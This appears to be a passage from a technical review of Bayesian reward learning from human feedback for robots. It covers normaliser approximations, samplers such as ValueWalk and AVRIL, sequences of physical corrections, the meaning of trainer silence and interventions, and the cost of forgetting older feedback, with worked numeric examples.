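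Hoegerman and Losey's version has another source of error, because their pseudocode simulates one trajectory and counts it K times. *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) notes that the exchange algorithm needs as many simulated observations as real ones. With one reused trajectory, the normalisers still cancel algebraically, but for K above 1 the walk no longer converges to the true posterior, even with a perfect inner sampler. After three horizontal demonstrations of the cup, the exact belief in "horizontal" is 99.99%, while reusing one simulated trajectory gives 98.5%. Simulating three trajectories would fix this but require more computation.

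### The simulated comparison

Hoegerman and Losey tested the methods on three simulated tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. Each task had two features. For each task, they created 100 simulated people with random weights, who gave three demonstrations each. The people were either noisy (β = 5) or consistent (β = 25). With β below 5, the simulated people acted almost at random, and with β above 25, they always chose the best trajectory. Hoegerman and Losey measured error as the distance between the true θ and the learner's mean estimate.

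Double Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest error in every task at both values of β, and ignoring the normaliser had the highest. For the pushing task at β = 5, the paper gives these comparisons:

| Double Metropolis-Hastings against | t statistic (99 degrees of freedom) | Average gap, in standard deviations of the paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring Z(θ) | 7.8 | 0.78 |
| Sampling Z(θ) | 3.0 | 0.30 |
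| Maximum | 3.7 | 0.37 |

The last column is the t statistic divided by the square root of 100. Ignoring the normaliser clearly makes the results much worse, while Double Metropolis-Hastings has a modest advantage over the other two shortcuts. On the cup example, it took 20% longer than either of them for the same number of iterations.

The simulated people followed the noisily rational model, and the robot could predict the outcome of every trajectory. The experiment therefore tests how well each method computes the posterior, not whether the human model is right. However, the methods ranked in the same order by error in the paper's ten-person study of physical corrections.

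### Sampling values instead of rewards

Many learners model a demonstration as a series of actions, as in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024). Like Ramachandran and Amir, Bajgar and colleagues score each action by its Q-value, Q(s, a), the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When there are only a few actions, the normaliser is a short sum. Finding the Q-values is harder, because the learner has to solve a planning problem for every reward it proposes. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) notes that solving one such problem can take hours in a complex environment, and a sampler may need to solve thousands.

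Bajgar and colleagues' method, ValueWalk, works in the opposite direction. It proposes Q-values and derives the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. If an action has a Q-value of 8, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 10, and γ is 0.9, the reward must be 8 − 9 = −1. This takes one subtraction and no planning. The learner then uses the Q-values to compute the likelihood and the derived rewards to compute the prior.

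The calculation also has a gradient, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. An ordinary random walk either takes small steps, which produce nearly identical samples, or large ones, which it mostly rejects. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo follows the slope of the posterior to reach distant points that are still plausible. The table compares ValueWalk with PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler, by the seconds each needs to produce the equivalent of one independent sample:

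| Sampler | Grid world with 9 states | With 36 states | With 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The researchers found no significant difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk in the smallest world. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks, it took 2 to 19 hours on a graphics processor, while Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL method took 1 to 5 minutes.

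AVRIL is fast because it uses variational inference, which approximates the posterior by adjusting the centres and widths of simple distributions such as bell curves. But it keeps only one estimate of the Q-values, which makes it overconfident. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps a distribution over them instead. In 100 random grid worlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, against 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. It was less accurate than ValueWalk about worst cases. When each method planned for the worst tenth of plausible rewards, the Q-based method's policy scored 50 on those rewards and ValueWalk's scored 62.

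Baur and colleagues extend AVRIL to their four types of feedback. The designer still has to set two weights in the training objective, one for staying close to the prior and one for keeping rewards and Q-values consistent.

### Shifting the weights after a push

A robot arm has to respond while the person is still pushing it, so Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (*Physical Interaction as Communication*, 2021) keep only the most probable θ and derive a rule for updating it almost instantly.

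The robot first bends its planned path ξ_r in the direction of the push to get the path the person seems to want, ξ_h. To avoid integrating over all the other paths, it approximates the normaliser by exp(R(ξ_r; θ)), the value for its own plan. With β = 1, and leaving out a penalty on effort that doesn't depend on θ, the likelihood becomes

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]).

The prior is a bell curve with variance α around the initial weights. Setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives

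θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)].

If a feature is higher on the corrected path than on the original, its weight goes up. Suppose the grocery-carrying robot has weights (2, −1) for clearance and squeeze, and a person's push changes its path's features from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.1). With α = 2, the new weights are (1.8, −1.6). The robot now penalizes squeezing more heavily, as the person wanted, but it also gives less weight to clearance, which the person may have reduced by accident.

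Losey and colleagues offer a variant that updates only the feature the person most likely meant to change, which in this example would leave clearance at 2. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, instead let the person move objects while the robot's motion stays fixed. When a cup stood next to a laptop, none of their models could learn that only the laptop mattered from arm corrections, but one did from traces in which the laptop moved.

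The update rule is closely related to the maximum method, since the robot's plan is the best path under its current weights. That path may not be best under other values of θ, so the approximation gets worse further from the current estimate. The rule also discards all uncertainty, and in some learners a constant step size causes forgetting. Even so, the rule performed almost as well as a fuller offline solution in Losey and colleagues' simulations.

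### The cost of a new event

| Method | What the learner keeps | What it does when an event arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | A probability for each candidate | Multiplies each one by a new likelihood |
| Metropolis-Hastings, including the Double version | Samples and past feedback | Runs the walk again on all the feedback |
| ValueWalk | Samples of Q-values and past demonstrations | Runs the sampler again on all the demonstrations |
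| Variational inference | A trained network and, usually, past feedback | Trains the network further |
| Online rule | One set of weights | Adds the scaled feature difference |

A learner that reruns its sampler after each of 100 events evaluates 5,050 likelihoods for every step of the walk, compared with 100 if it samples only once, at the end. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept the extra computation in small grid worlds, where they compute the posterior from the whole data set before choosing each new request. If the reward is linear and every demonstration comes from the same environment, the learner can save some work by storing only the sum of the features and the number of demonstrations, but it still has to sample again after each event.

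It can also estimate the normaliser Z(θ) in advance, because in a fixed environment Z(θ) doesn't depend on what the person does. Haran and colleagues describe a method that estimates Z(θ) at selected values of θ and interpolates between them. On their image problem this took 2.4 minutes, the shortest time of any method that passed the diagnostic. The approach suits repeated demonstrations of one task better than corrections, because the normaliser for corrections can change with the robot's planned path.

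Sequential Monte Carlo updates the belief after each new event without recomputing it from scratch. The learner keeps a set of sampled rewards, multiplies each sample's weight by the likelihood of the new event, and replaces samples whose weights have become negligible. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) uses this method to update beliefs about Q-values as data arrive, and uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo when the data set is complete. For demonstrations, computing each new weight would still require Z(θ) or an estimate of it.

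*Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) presents a method for training neural networks that updates every parameter after each observation without storing old data. The method saves time by tracking uncertainty fully in the last layer and only approximately in the others. The paper's experiments involve choosing actions and optimising functions, not inferring what a person wants.

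*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides the most direct recent evidence on sequential reward learning. Its learner chose up to 30 starting points for short demonstrations and performed nearly as well as ValueWalk throughout, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten.

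## What if each piece of feedback depends on the ones before it?

Multiplying likelihoods treats every feedback event as a fresh judgement. But people repeat themselves, repair the side effects of their own corrections, and judge the learner against how it behaved a minute ago. A rule that covers all these cases conditions each event on the earlier ones:

P(c₁, …, c_K | θ) = P(c₁ | θ) × P(c₂ | c₁, θ) × … × P(c_K | c₁, …, c_K₋₁, θ).

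A learner that assumes conditional independence leaves earlier events out of every factor of the likelihood. This can make it overconfident or shift its belief in the wrong direction.

### Counting one judgement five times

When the owner of the grocery-carrying robot picks the slow path over the fast one, the log odds that the owner is careful rise by 1, and the robot's belief goes from 50% to 73%. Suppose the owner then gives the same answer four more times out of habit, without looking at the paths again. If the robot treats the five answers as independent, its log odds rise to 5 and its belief to 99%. The owner has made only one judgement, so the belief should have stayed at 73%.

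Most repetition is less extreme. Suppose the owner automatically repeats the last answer with probability r, and otherwise makes a new judgment. After one "slow", a careful owner says "slow" again with probability r + (1 − r) × 0.731, and a hurried owner with probability r + (1 − r) × 0.269.

| Chance of an automatic repeat (r) | Log odds from each repeat | Log odds after five "slow" answers | Belief that the owner is careful |
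|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.31 | 2.24 | 90% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 1.19 | 77% |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 73% |

A changed answer counts as much as it would if the answers were independent. Owners switch answers only when they judge afresh, and the probability of that, 1 − r, is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels. A "fast" after a "slow" therefore subtracts 1 from the log odds for any r below 1. The robot can't work out r from five matching answers, because an owner who thinks each time may well give the same answers as one who repeats the previous answer without thinking.

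Double counting makes a learner too sure of a conclusion that the evidence does support. With physical corrections, ignoring dependence can reverse the conclusion.

### Scoring a whole sequence of corrections

Pushing a robot arm rarely changes only one thing. Ngui and colleagues point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Li and colleagues study a case where the side effects are unavoidable. Two robot arms hold a bag of groceries, and a person can move only one arm at a time. To send the bag to the other side of the table, the person pushes one arm and then the other. The first push makes sense only together with the second, because the first squeezes or stretches the bag and the second restores its shape.

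Their method gives a likelihood to the whole sequence of K corrections:

1. The robot bends its original path ξ₀ in the direction of the first push, a₁, to get ξ₁. It bends ξ₁ in the direction of the second push to get ξ₂, and so on.
2. For each candidate θ, it computes a score that Li and colleagues call the accumulated evidence:

   D(θ) = Σᵢ α^(K−i) R(ξᵢ; θ) − γ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖².

3. It turns the score into a likelihood by comparing it with the scores of all the other sequences of K corrections that the person could have given.

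The first sum in D includes the intermediate paths as well as the last one, because people won't crush the groceries to save themselves a push. The factor α, which the next section examines, gives earlier paths less weight. The second sum penalizes effort. People avoid needless work, so a reward function that makes some of the pushes pointless is less likely to be the true one.

The normaliser in step 3 runs over every possible sequence of pushes, and Li and colleagues approximate it with the maximum method. The likelihood becomes

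P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | ξ₀, θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)),

where D*(θ) is the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could achieve under θ. Finding D* means choosing both when to push and how hard. The search algorithm samples the times at random and then improves the forces by following the gradient. This is too slow to do during the task, but D* depends only on the robot's original path, θ and the settings α and γ. The robot can therefore compute it offline for a set of candidate rewards and store the results.

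Online, the robot only computes D for the pushes it has received, looks up D*, updates its belief and plans a new path. After each push, it rescores the whole sequence and applies the result to its original prior, because a new push can change how an earlier one should be interpreted. The stored D* values apply to only one starting path, so a new task or plan requires more offline computation.

A small example shows what the sequence adds. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the person's weights for progress towards the right basket and for squeeze. The weights are (3, −4) if the person minds squeezing and (3, 0) if they don't. Each push has an effort penalty of 0.5, and α and β are both 1.

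| Planned path | Progress | Squeeze | Reward if the person minds | Reward if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first push | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| After the second push | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A learner that assumes independence compares each push with the best thing the person could have done at that moment. If the person minds squeezing, the first push scores −1.5, while leaving the arm alone would have scored 0. If the person doesn't mind, pushing was the best choice. The first push therefore lowers the log odds that the person minds by 1.5. The second push raises them by only 0.5, the effort that a person who doesn't mind would have saved by stopping. The total is −1, so the robot assigns a probability of only 27% that the person minds squeezing.

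The sequence learner compares the pair of pushes with the best possible pair, where a push can have zero force. If the person minds, the two pushes score −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, and no other pair scores higher. If the person doesn't mind, the pushes score 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, but stopping after the first would have scored 5.5. The log odds that the person minds are therefore +0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. After the first push alone, both learners put that probability at 18%. It rises for the sequence learner because the second push lets it treat the first as a step toward something better.

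### Sequence, Independent and Final

Li and colleagues compared their learner, Sequence, with two others. Independent gives each correction its own likelihood and multiplies these likelihoods together. Final compares only the last path with the original one, after the person has finished making corrections. Final would do well in the example above, since the last path is exactly what the person wants. It does poorly when the person can't fix everything. With two arms, the final path may keep the right distance from an obstacle in one stretch and hold the bag correctly in another, without doing both throughout.

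In the web study, 15 people used arrow keys to steer simulated robots past a danger zone to a goal. They taught either one robot or a team of two that had to keep formation. With the team, they could correct only one robot at a time. Sequence was the most accurate learner in both settings. Final was about as accurate with one robot but much less accurate with two, as one would expect if people could make the single robot's path nearly perfect.

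In the in-person study, nine people each corrected the two-armed robot over five episodes. The robot had to identify each person's reward from three candidates.

| Learner | Evidence it uses | When it learns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | All corrections, scored together | During the task | 82% |
| Final | Original and last paths | After the task | 53% |
| Independent | Each correction, scored separately | During the task | 31% |

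These figures are 37, 24 and 14 of the 45 episodes. Guessing would get about 15 right, so Independent did no better than chance. The probability it assigned to the true reward sometimes started high but fell below that of other candidates as corrections arrived. Redirecting this robot always distorts the bag briefly, so even an ideal teacher's pushes look like indifference to the groceries. In the worked example, a second episode like the first would lower the probability that the person minds squeezing from 27% to 12% under Independent, and raise it from 62% to 73% under Sequence.

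The gap between Sequence and Independent is large, but the study is small and favours Sequence in some ways. The researchers assigned the preference, explained it, and showed participants a robot path that satisfied it. They also asked participants to correct the robot while keeping their effort low, which is the trade-off that D assumes. Everyone taught the robot to use the left-hand container and not to squeeze or stretch the bag, so the results don't show whether Sequence would recognise someone who didn't care about squeezing. The learner also only had to choose among three candidates, which is much easier than estimating continuous weights.

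Hoegerman and Losey tested the same idea with continuous weights. Ten people corrected a robot arm on three tasks: pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, handing over coffee and then moving away, and pushing a box. For each task they taught three different rewards, after watching the ideal motion for each. The dependent model scores the whole set of corrected paths, adding up their rewards and subtracting the squared distance between each path and the one before:

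R(D; θ) = Σᵢ [R(ξᵢ; θ) − ‖ξᵢ − ξᵢ₋₁‖²],

where D is now the set of paths and the sum starts from the second path. Its normaliser runs over whole sets of corrections.

Hoegerman and Losey report that people often used one correction to fix what had gone wrong in the last. Modelling dependence between corrections lowered the error in the estimated weights by an average of about 0.58 standard deviations of the paired difference (F(1, 29) = 10.1). The error fell with all four ways of handling the normaliser, including Double Metropolis-Hastings. Again, the researchers had told participants what to want. The 29 degrees of freedom also imply 30 units of analysis, so the test seems to treat each person's three tasks as separate evidence. This is itself a mild form of double counting, and it probably makes the result less certain than the statistic suggests.

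### Feedback that depends on how the learner is doing

Praise and criticism often depend on what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (harsh punishment) to 50 (generous reward).

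The researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them what each kind of dog did. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. If feedback measured only the quality of the action, the first step of that round should have received the same score in all three groups.

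| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the detour when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. A learner that assumes feedback depends only on the action would treat these responses as contradictory evidence about the detour.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage of an action, which is its long-run value minus the average value of what the learner currently does:

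A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the green route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest permitted route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +5 for a dog that usually crosses the green and −5 for one that usually takes the shortest permitted route, even though the trainer's preferences are the same in both cases.

The experiment supports the general claim better than it supports this formula. A dog that always takes the detour gains no advantage by taking it again, so the feedback it received should have been close to zero. Instead it received the lowest average score of the three, although the difference from the "good" group wasn't statistically significant. Participants had already spent two rounds training the dog and may have expected it to have improved.

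The formula could also explain why trainers give less praise over time. If a good action is worth 10 and the alternative 0, the good action has an advantage of 5 when the learner chooses it half the time, 1 when it does so 90% of the time, and 0 once it always does. Fatigue would produce the same decline, so fading praise alone can't show which explanation is right.

A learner that treats each score as a measurement of reward can make mistakes when praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a wheeled robot and TAMER, an earlier method that learns a reward function from such scores. They used many rapid rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The reward was smaller than the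 earlier burst, so it lowered the robot's estimate of how good staying still was.

The COACH algorithm treats feedback as an estimate of advantage and adjusts the robot's policy directly, so any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. One of the algorithm's developers did the training, so the demonstration doesn't show how well COACH works with novices.

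A Bayesian learner can handle this kind of dependence by including its own recent behaviour in the circumstances Qₖ of each event. If the trainer's response depends only on θ and that behaviour, the events are conditionally independent again, and the product rule works. It is hard to know which behaviour to include, because the trainer judges the learner by what they noticed and remember.

### What silence conveys

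Trainers don't respond to every action, and what their silence means depends on their habits. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model a trainer who first judges whether an action was right, making a mistake with probability ε. If the trainer thinks it was right, they stay silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise reward it. If they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punish it. The probabilities of silence are then

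P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻,

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

With ε = 0.1, three kinds of trainer give silence three different meanings:

| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Shift in log odds that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 82% | −1.5 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
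| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | +1.5 |

An explicit reward adds 2.2 to the log odds for any of these trainers, so silence can be more than two-thirds as informative as one. But if a learner assumes its trainer mostly punishes when the trainer mostly rewards, every silence after a mistake makes the learner more confident that the mistake was right. Treating silence as uninformative is safer but ignores evidence.

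No single default suits everyone. In 227 training sessions with volunteers, who included members of dog-training forums, Loftin and colleagues classed 125 as mostly rewarding, 93 as balanced, 6 as mostly punishing and 3 as inactive. Sessions with paid online workers were mostly balanced (446 of 519), and the results were similar whether the workers were training a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

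The learner can infer the trainer's habits along with the target behaviour. It can use explicit feedback to learn which action is right in some situations, then check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there. The feedback events are independent once the trainer's habits are fixed, but until the learner knows those habits, each silence helps it interpret the others.

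In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog that had to chase away rats arriving from 12 directions. A learner that inferred the trainer's habits reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for one that assumed a balanced trainer. The participants came from dog-training forums, where people tend to reward good behaviour and ignore mistakes, so silence was unusually informative. Only 26 of the 43 participants finished training at least one dog.

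Designers can also influence what a trainer means by silence. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), Cederborg and colleagues did this by telling trainers how the learner would interpret silence. The learner performed well only if its interpretation matched the instructions.

### When people intervene only if they need to

A person supervising a competent robot is silent nearly all the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the choice to step in by comparing the action the person would take with what they expect the robot to do:

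P(intervene | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected Q of the robot's action − c).

Here a is the person's own preferred action, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the difference into a probability. The expectation is over the person's mental model of the robot, because they have to decide whether to intervene before seeing what it does. Silence therefore indicates only that the person expected the robot to do well enough, not that they approved of what it actually did.

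Suppose the person's own action is worth 3, and they expect the robot's to be worth either 2.5 or 0. If intervening is easy (c = 1), they stay silent with probability 69% in the first case and 2% in the second, so a moment of silence adds 3.4 to the log odds that they expect 2.5 rather than 0. If intervening is hard (c = 4), the probabilities are nearly 100% and 84%, and the robot learns little from silence, which adds less than 0.2.

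Double counting is also a risk with MILE, which scores each timestep as a separate decision. If a robot with ten timesteps a second used this likelihood to update a belief, one second of inattention would count as ten endorsements. Korkmaz and Bıyık found that MILE matched or beat the other methods in four simulated tasks, but the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own model.

Real supervisors also take the robot's record into account. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people watch a robot arm place blocks in matching holes. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and 75% for the others. People more often withheld necessary corrections from the worse robot, and more often gave the better one corrections it didn't need. The researchers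 had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its errors. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script, so some of those with the worse robot may have given up on it. A robot that treats silence as approval would therefore be most misled when it is performing badly.

People also seem to respond to a stretch of behaviour more than to a single bad action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. People tended to intervene when progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, while the quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best one available, was nearly the same whether or not they intervened. A learner that attributes an intervention to the last action before it will therefore often pick the wrong action. The researchers also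 built a simulated supervisor that intervenes when progress over the last k steps falls below a threshold. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order by final success with this supervisor as with real people, although the researchers had tuned k and the threshold on human data.

If the timing of an intervention reflects what came before it, the timing can also help reveal what the person wants. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 3,585 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm to infer where each person wanted a block to go. When the learner knew where people grabbed the arm and which direction they first moved it, also using the timing improved its guesses. Timing did not help when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the robot's motion, when the arm was usually near its goal. It also did not help once the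 learner could see where the person let go. To combine timing with position, the researchers raised the timing likelihood to the power 0.8 and the position likelihood to the power 0.2, which gives each less weight than simply multiplying them would.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) reuse 876 of these corrections and break each one into many small comparisons. They assume the robot was getting worse before the person intervened, so each moment in that period counts as better than the next. After the intervention, the corrected path counts as better than the planned one at each of 30 matched points. The later comparisons were especially useful for inferring the goal, and the earlier ones for predicting when a person would intervene. Using both sets did well at each task, but not significantly better than using the stronger set alone.

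Breaking up a correction this way could easily inflate the evidence. A 100-step approach yields 99 comparisons between neighbouring moments, or 4,950 if the learner compares every pair, and all of them come from one decision to intervene. When inferring the goal, Wang and Fitzgerald average the log likelihoods instead of adding them, so a correction doesn't gain weight just because the robot moved for longer beforehand. Averaging gives all the comparisons together about as much weight as a single one. That may be too little, because the corrected path can contain several separate clues about what the person wants.

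## Should older feedback count for less if the person's goal is fixed?

Some learners give recent feedback more weight than old feedback, which discards information if the person's goal is fixed and the learner's model of the person is correct. The first correction is evidence about the same θ as the latest one, and its age doesn't make it less reliable. Discounting can still help when the learner's calculations are approximate or its model of the person is wrong, but there is usually a better remedy.

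### Why the baseline is full weight

The posterior contains everything that the feedback reveals about θ. The learner chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the posterior, so no other way of using the same feedback can achieve a higher reward on average, over the reward functions and feedback that the prior and the human model predict. Discounting older feedback can at best match that average. It can do better in particular cases, such as when the early answers happened to be mistakes, but a correct human model already accounts for the chance of mistakes.

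In a related argument about ignoring evidence altogether, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Intuitively, someone who has the evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

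*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Bayesian learners don't forget. To define forgetting, the paper imagines a learner generating feedback from its own predictions and updating on it. This feedback contains nothing new, so the learner's predictions should stay the same on average. If they drift, the learner has lost something it knew.

Suppose the grocery-carrying robot is 73% sure that its owner is careful. It gives a 61% chance to the answer "slow", which would raise its belief to 88%, and a 39% chance to "fast", which would lower it to 50%. Weighted by their chances, those two beliefs average 73%, as they should if the robot forgets nothing. A robot that shrinks its old log odds by a fifth before each update would end up at 86% or 45%, an average of 70%, so it would expect to become less sure even though it has learned nothing new.

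The theorem assumes that the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly, that it can make predictions from its current belief without its past states, and that it predicts by averaging over θ according to that belief. The remaining assumptions only ensure that the integrals exist. The theorem doesn't require a correct human model, because the imaginary feedback comes from the learner, not the person. A learner with a badly wrong model can therefore pass this test for forgetting. Sanati and colleagues note that a learner that ignores all feedback can pass it too.

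Every updating rule other than Bayes' loses information under a measure proposed by the statistician Arnold Zellner, but *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) argues that this result depends on the choice of measure. A more practical test is how well the learner predicts new data. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) uses this test, with a large-sample approximation, to find the best exponent for the likelihood of a block of old data. When the old and new data are fully compatible, the best exponent is exactly 1.

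### What forgetting costs

The standard way to discount old feedback is exponential forgetting. Before each update, the learner raises its old posterior to the power λ and the original prior to the power 1 − λ. It then multiplies by the new likelihood:

bₖ(θ) ∝ P(cₖ | Qₖ, θ) × bₖ₋₁(θ)^λ × b₀(θ)^(1−λ).

*Dirichlet process mixture models for non-stationary data streams* (Casado and Pérez, 2022) uses this scheme to group data that arrive in batches. With λ = 1 it is the ordinary update, and with λ = 0 the learner restarts from the original prior each time. For values in between, each event pulls the belief part of the way back towards the prior.

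With two hypotheses, the new log odds are λ times the old log odds, plus (1 − λ) times the prior log odds, plus the new evidence. In the example with the careful or hurried owner, the priors are equal and each answer adds 1 or −1 to the log odds. If λ = 0.8, the latest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. These weights always add up to less than 5, so the log odds stay below 5 however many times the owner answers "slow".

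How often the robot backs the wrong hypothesis also depends on the noise in the log odds. The average log odds grow with the sum of the weights, which approaches 5, and their variance grows with the sum of the squared weights, which approaches 2.78. Since 5² / 2.78 ≈ 9, the robot does about as well as one that weights nine answers equally. In general, the limit is (1 + λ) / (1 − λ) answers. The table uses a normal approximation for the chance of backing the wrong hypothesis.

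| Answers received | Chance of error with full memory | Equivalent number of answers with λ = 0.8 | Chance of error with λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 4.6 | 13% |
| 10 | 5% | 7.3 | 8% |
| 20 | 1% | 8.8 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 9.0 | 6% |

Forgetting adds little error at first, but the error levels off near 6%, while with full memory it keeps falling towards zero. The forgetful robot is also easily swayed. If the owner is careful, its log odds hover around 2.3, which means it is about 91% sure that the owner is careful. One "fast" answer lowers this to 70% and a second lowers it to 42%, even after a hundred earlier answers.

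Discounting older feedback also does harm when new feedback is uninformative. If a robot is 95% sure of the person's goal and then asks ten questions about identical paths, it learns nothing from the answers, but with λ = 0.8 its belief falls to 58%. The ordinary update would keep it at 95%.

A designer who doesn't know whether to discount older feedback can have the learner estimate the forgetting factor λ. *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (2017) puts a prior on λ and infers its value as the data arrive. Casado and Pérez extend this approach so that each part of the model can have its own forgetting rate.

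If the goal is fixed, λ should be 1, but a learner that adapts λ may not settle on that value. *Online Spectral Density Estimation* (2025), which concerns signals rather than human feedback, reports that adaptive forgetting factors stayed around 0.9 in simulations even when nothing was changing, which made the estimates noisier than necessary. At 0.9, the grocery robot would never have more than 19 answers' worth of evidence. The paper uses a prior to push the factor towards 0.999 or higher, which would raise the limit to about 2,000.

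*CRPS Learning* (2021) comes to a similar conclusion about forgetting in methods that combine several forecasters' predictions. Forgetting makes sense if abrupt changes are likely, but exponential forgetting loses the usual guarantees about long-run performance, and the best settings are usually close to no forgetting.

### What α means in a sequence of corrections

The accumulated-evidence score D(θ) of Li and colleagues multiplies the reward of the path after the i-th of K pushes by α^(K−i), so earlier paths count for less when α is below 1. This resembles a forgetting factor, but it doesn't apply to the effort term, where the first push counts as much as the last. The weight α also affects D*(θ), the best achievable score, and so changes which sequences the learner predicts from a person with weights θ.

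This makes α part of the human model. If α is 1, the person cares as much about the robot's path after the first push as about its path after the last. If α is 0, they care only about the final path and the effort of getting there. The forgetting factor λ instead describes what the learner does with its own past beliefs, and a learner could use both α and λ.

A small example shows the difference α makes. Suppose the robot's path crosses a wet patch and clips a hat, and each push can fix only one of these problems. The robot has two hypotheses about the person's penalties: either 3 for the wet patch and 1 for the hat, or the reverse. Each push has an effort penalty of 0.5, and β is 1. The person fixes the wet patch first and then the hat.

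| Planned path | Reward if the wet patch matters more | Reward if the hat matters more |
|---|---|---|
| After the first push | −1 | −3 |
| After the second push | 0 | 0 |

If the wet patch matters more, the person chose the best possible order, but if the hat matters more, fixing it first would have scored 2α higher. The two pushes therefore add 2α to the log odds that the wet patch matters more. With α = 1, the probability that it does rises from 50% to 88%. With α = 0, the probability stays at 50%, because someone who cares only about the end result has no reason to prefer either order.

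In the earlier example, where two pushes first squeeze a bag of groceries and then restore its shape, α makes no difference. It changes the score of the actual pushes and the score of the best alternative by the same amount, so the probability that the person minds squeezing is 62% for any α from 0 to 1. This is true only if the normaliser also includes α. A robot that set α to 0 for the pushes it saw but used values of D* computed with α = 1 would put the probability at 99%.

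Setting α to 0 gives a learner similar to Final, which compares only the last path with the original, but the two treat effort differently. If a person pushes the arm left and then back to where it was, the score with α = 0 includes the effort of both pushes, while Final compares two identical paths. Final identified the right reward less often than Sequence in the two-armed grocery study, which suggests that the intermediate paths contain useful evidence. But the preprint gives no value for α and no results for different values, so it doesn't show how much weight earlier paths should get.

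### Old approximation errors

Exact Bayesian inference introduces no approximation error, but most practical learners only approximate it. If a learner replaces its posterior with a simpler distribution after every event, the error from each replacement carries into the next update. Discounting the old belief also reduces the effect of these errors.

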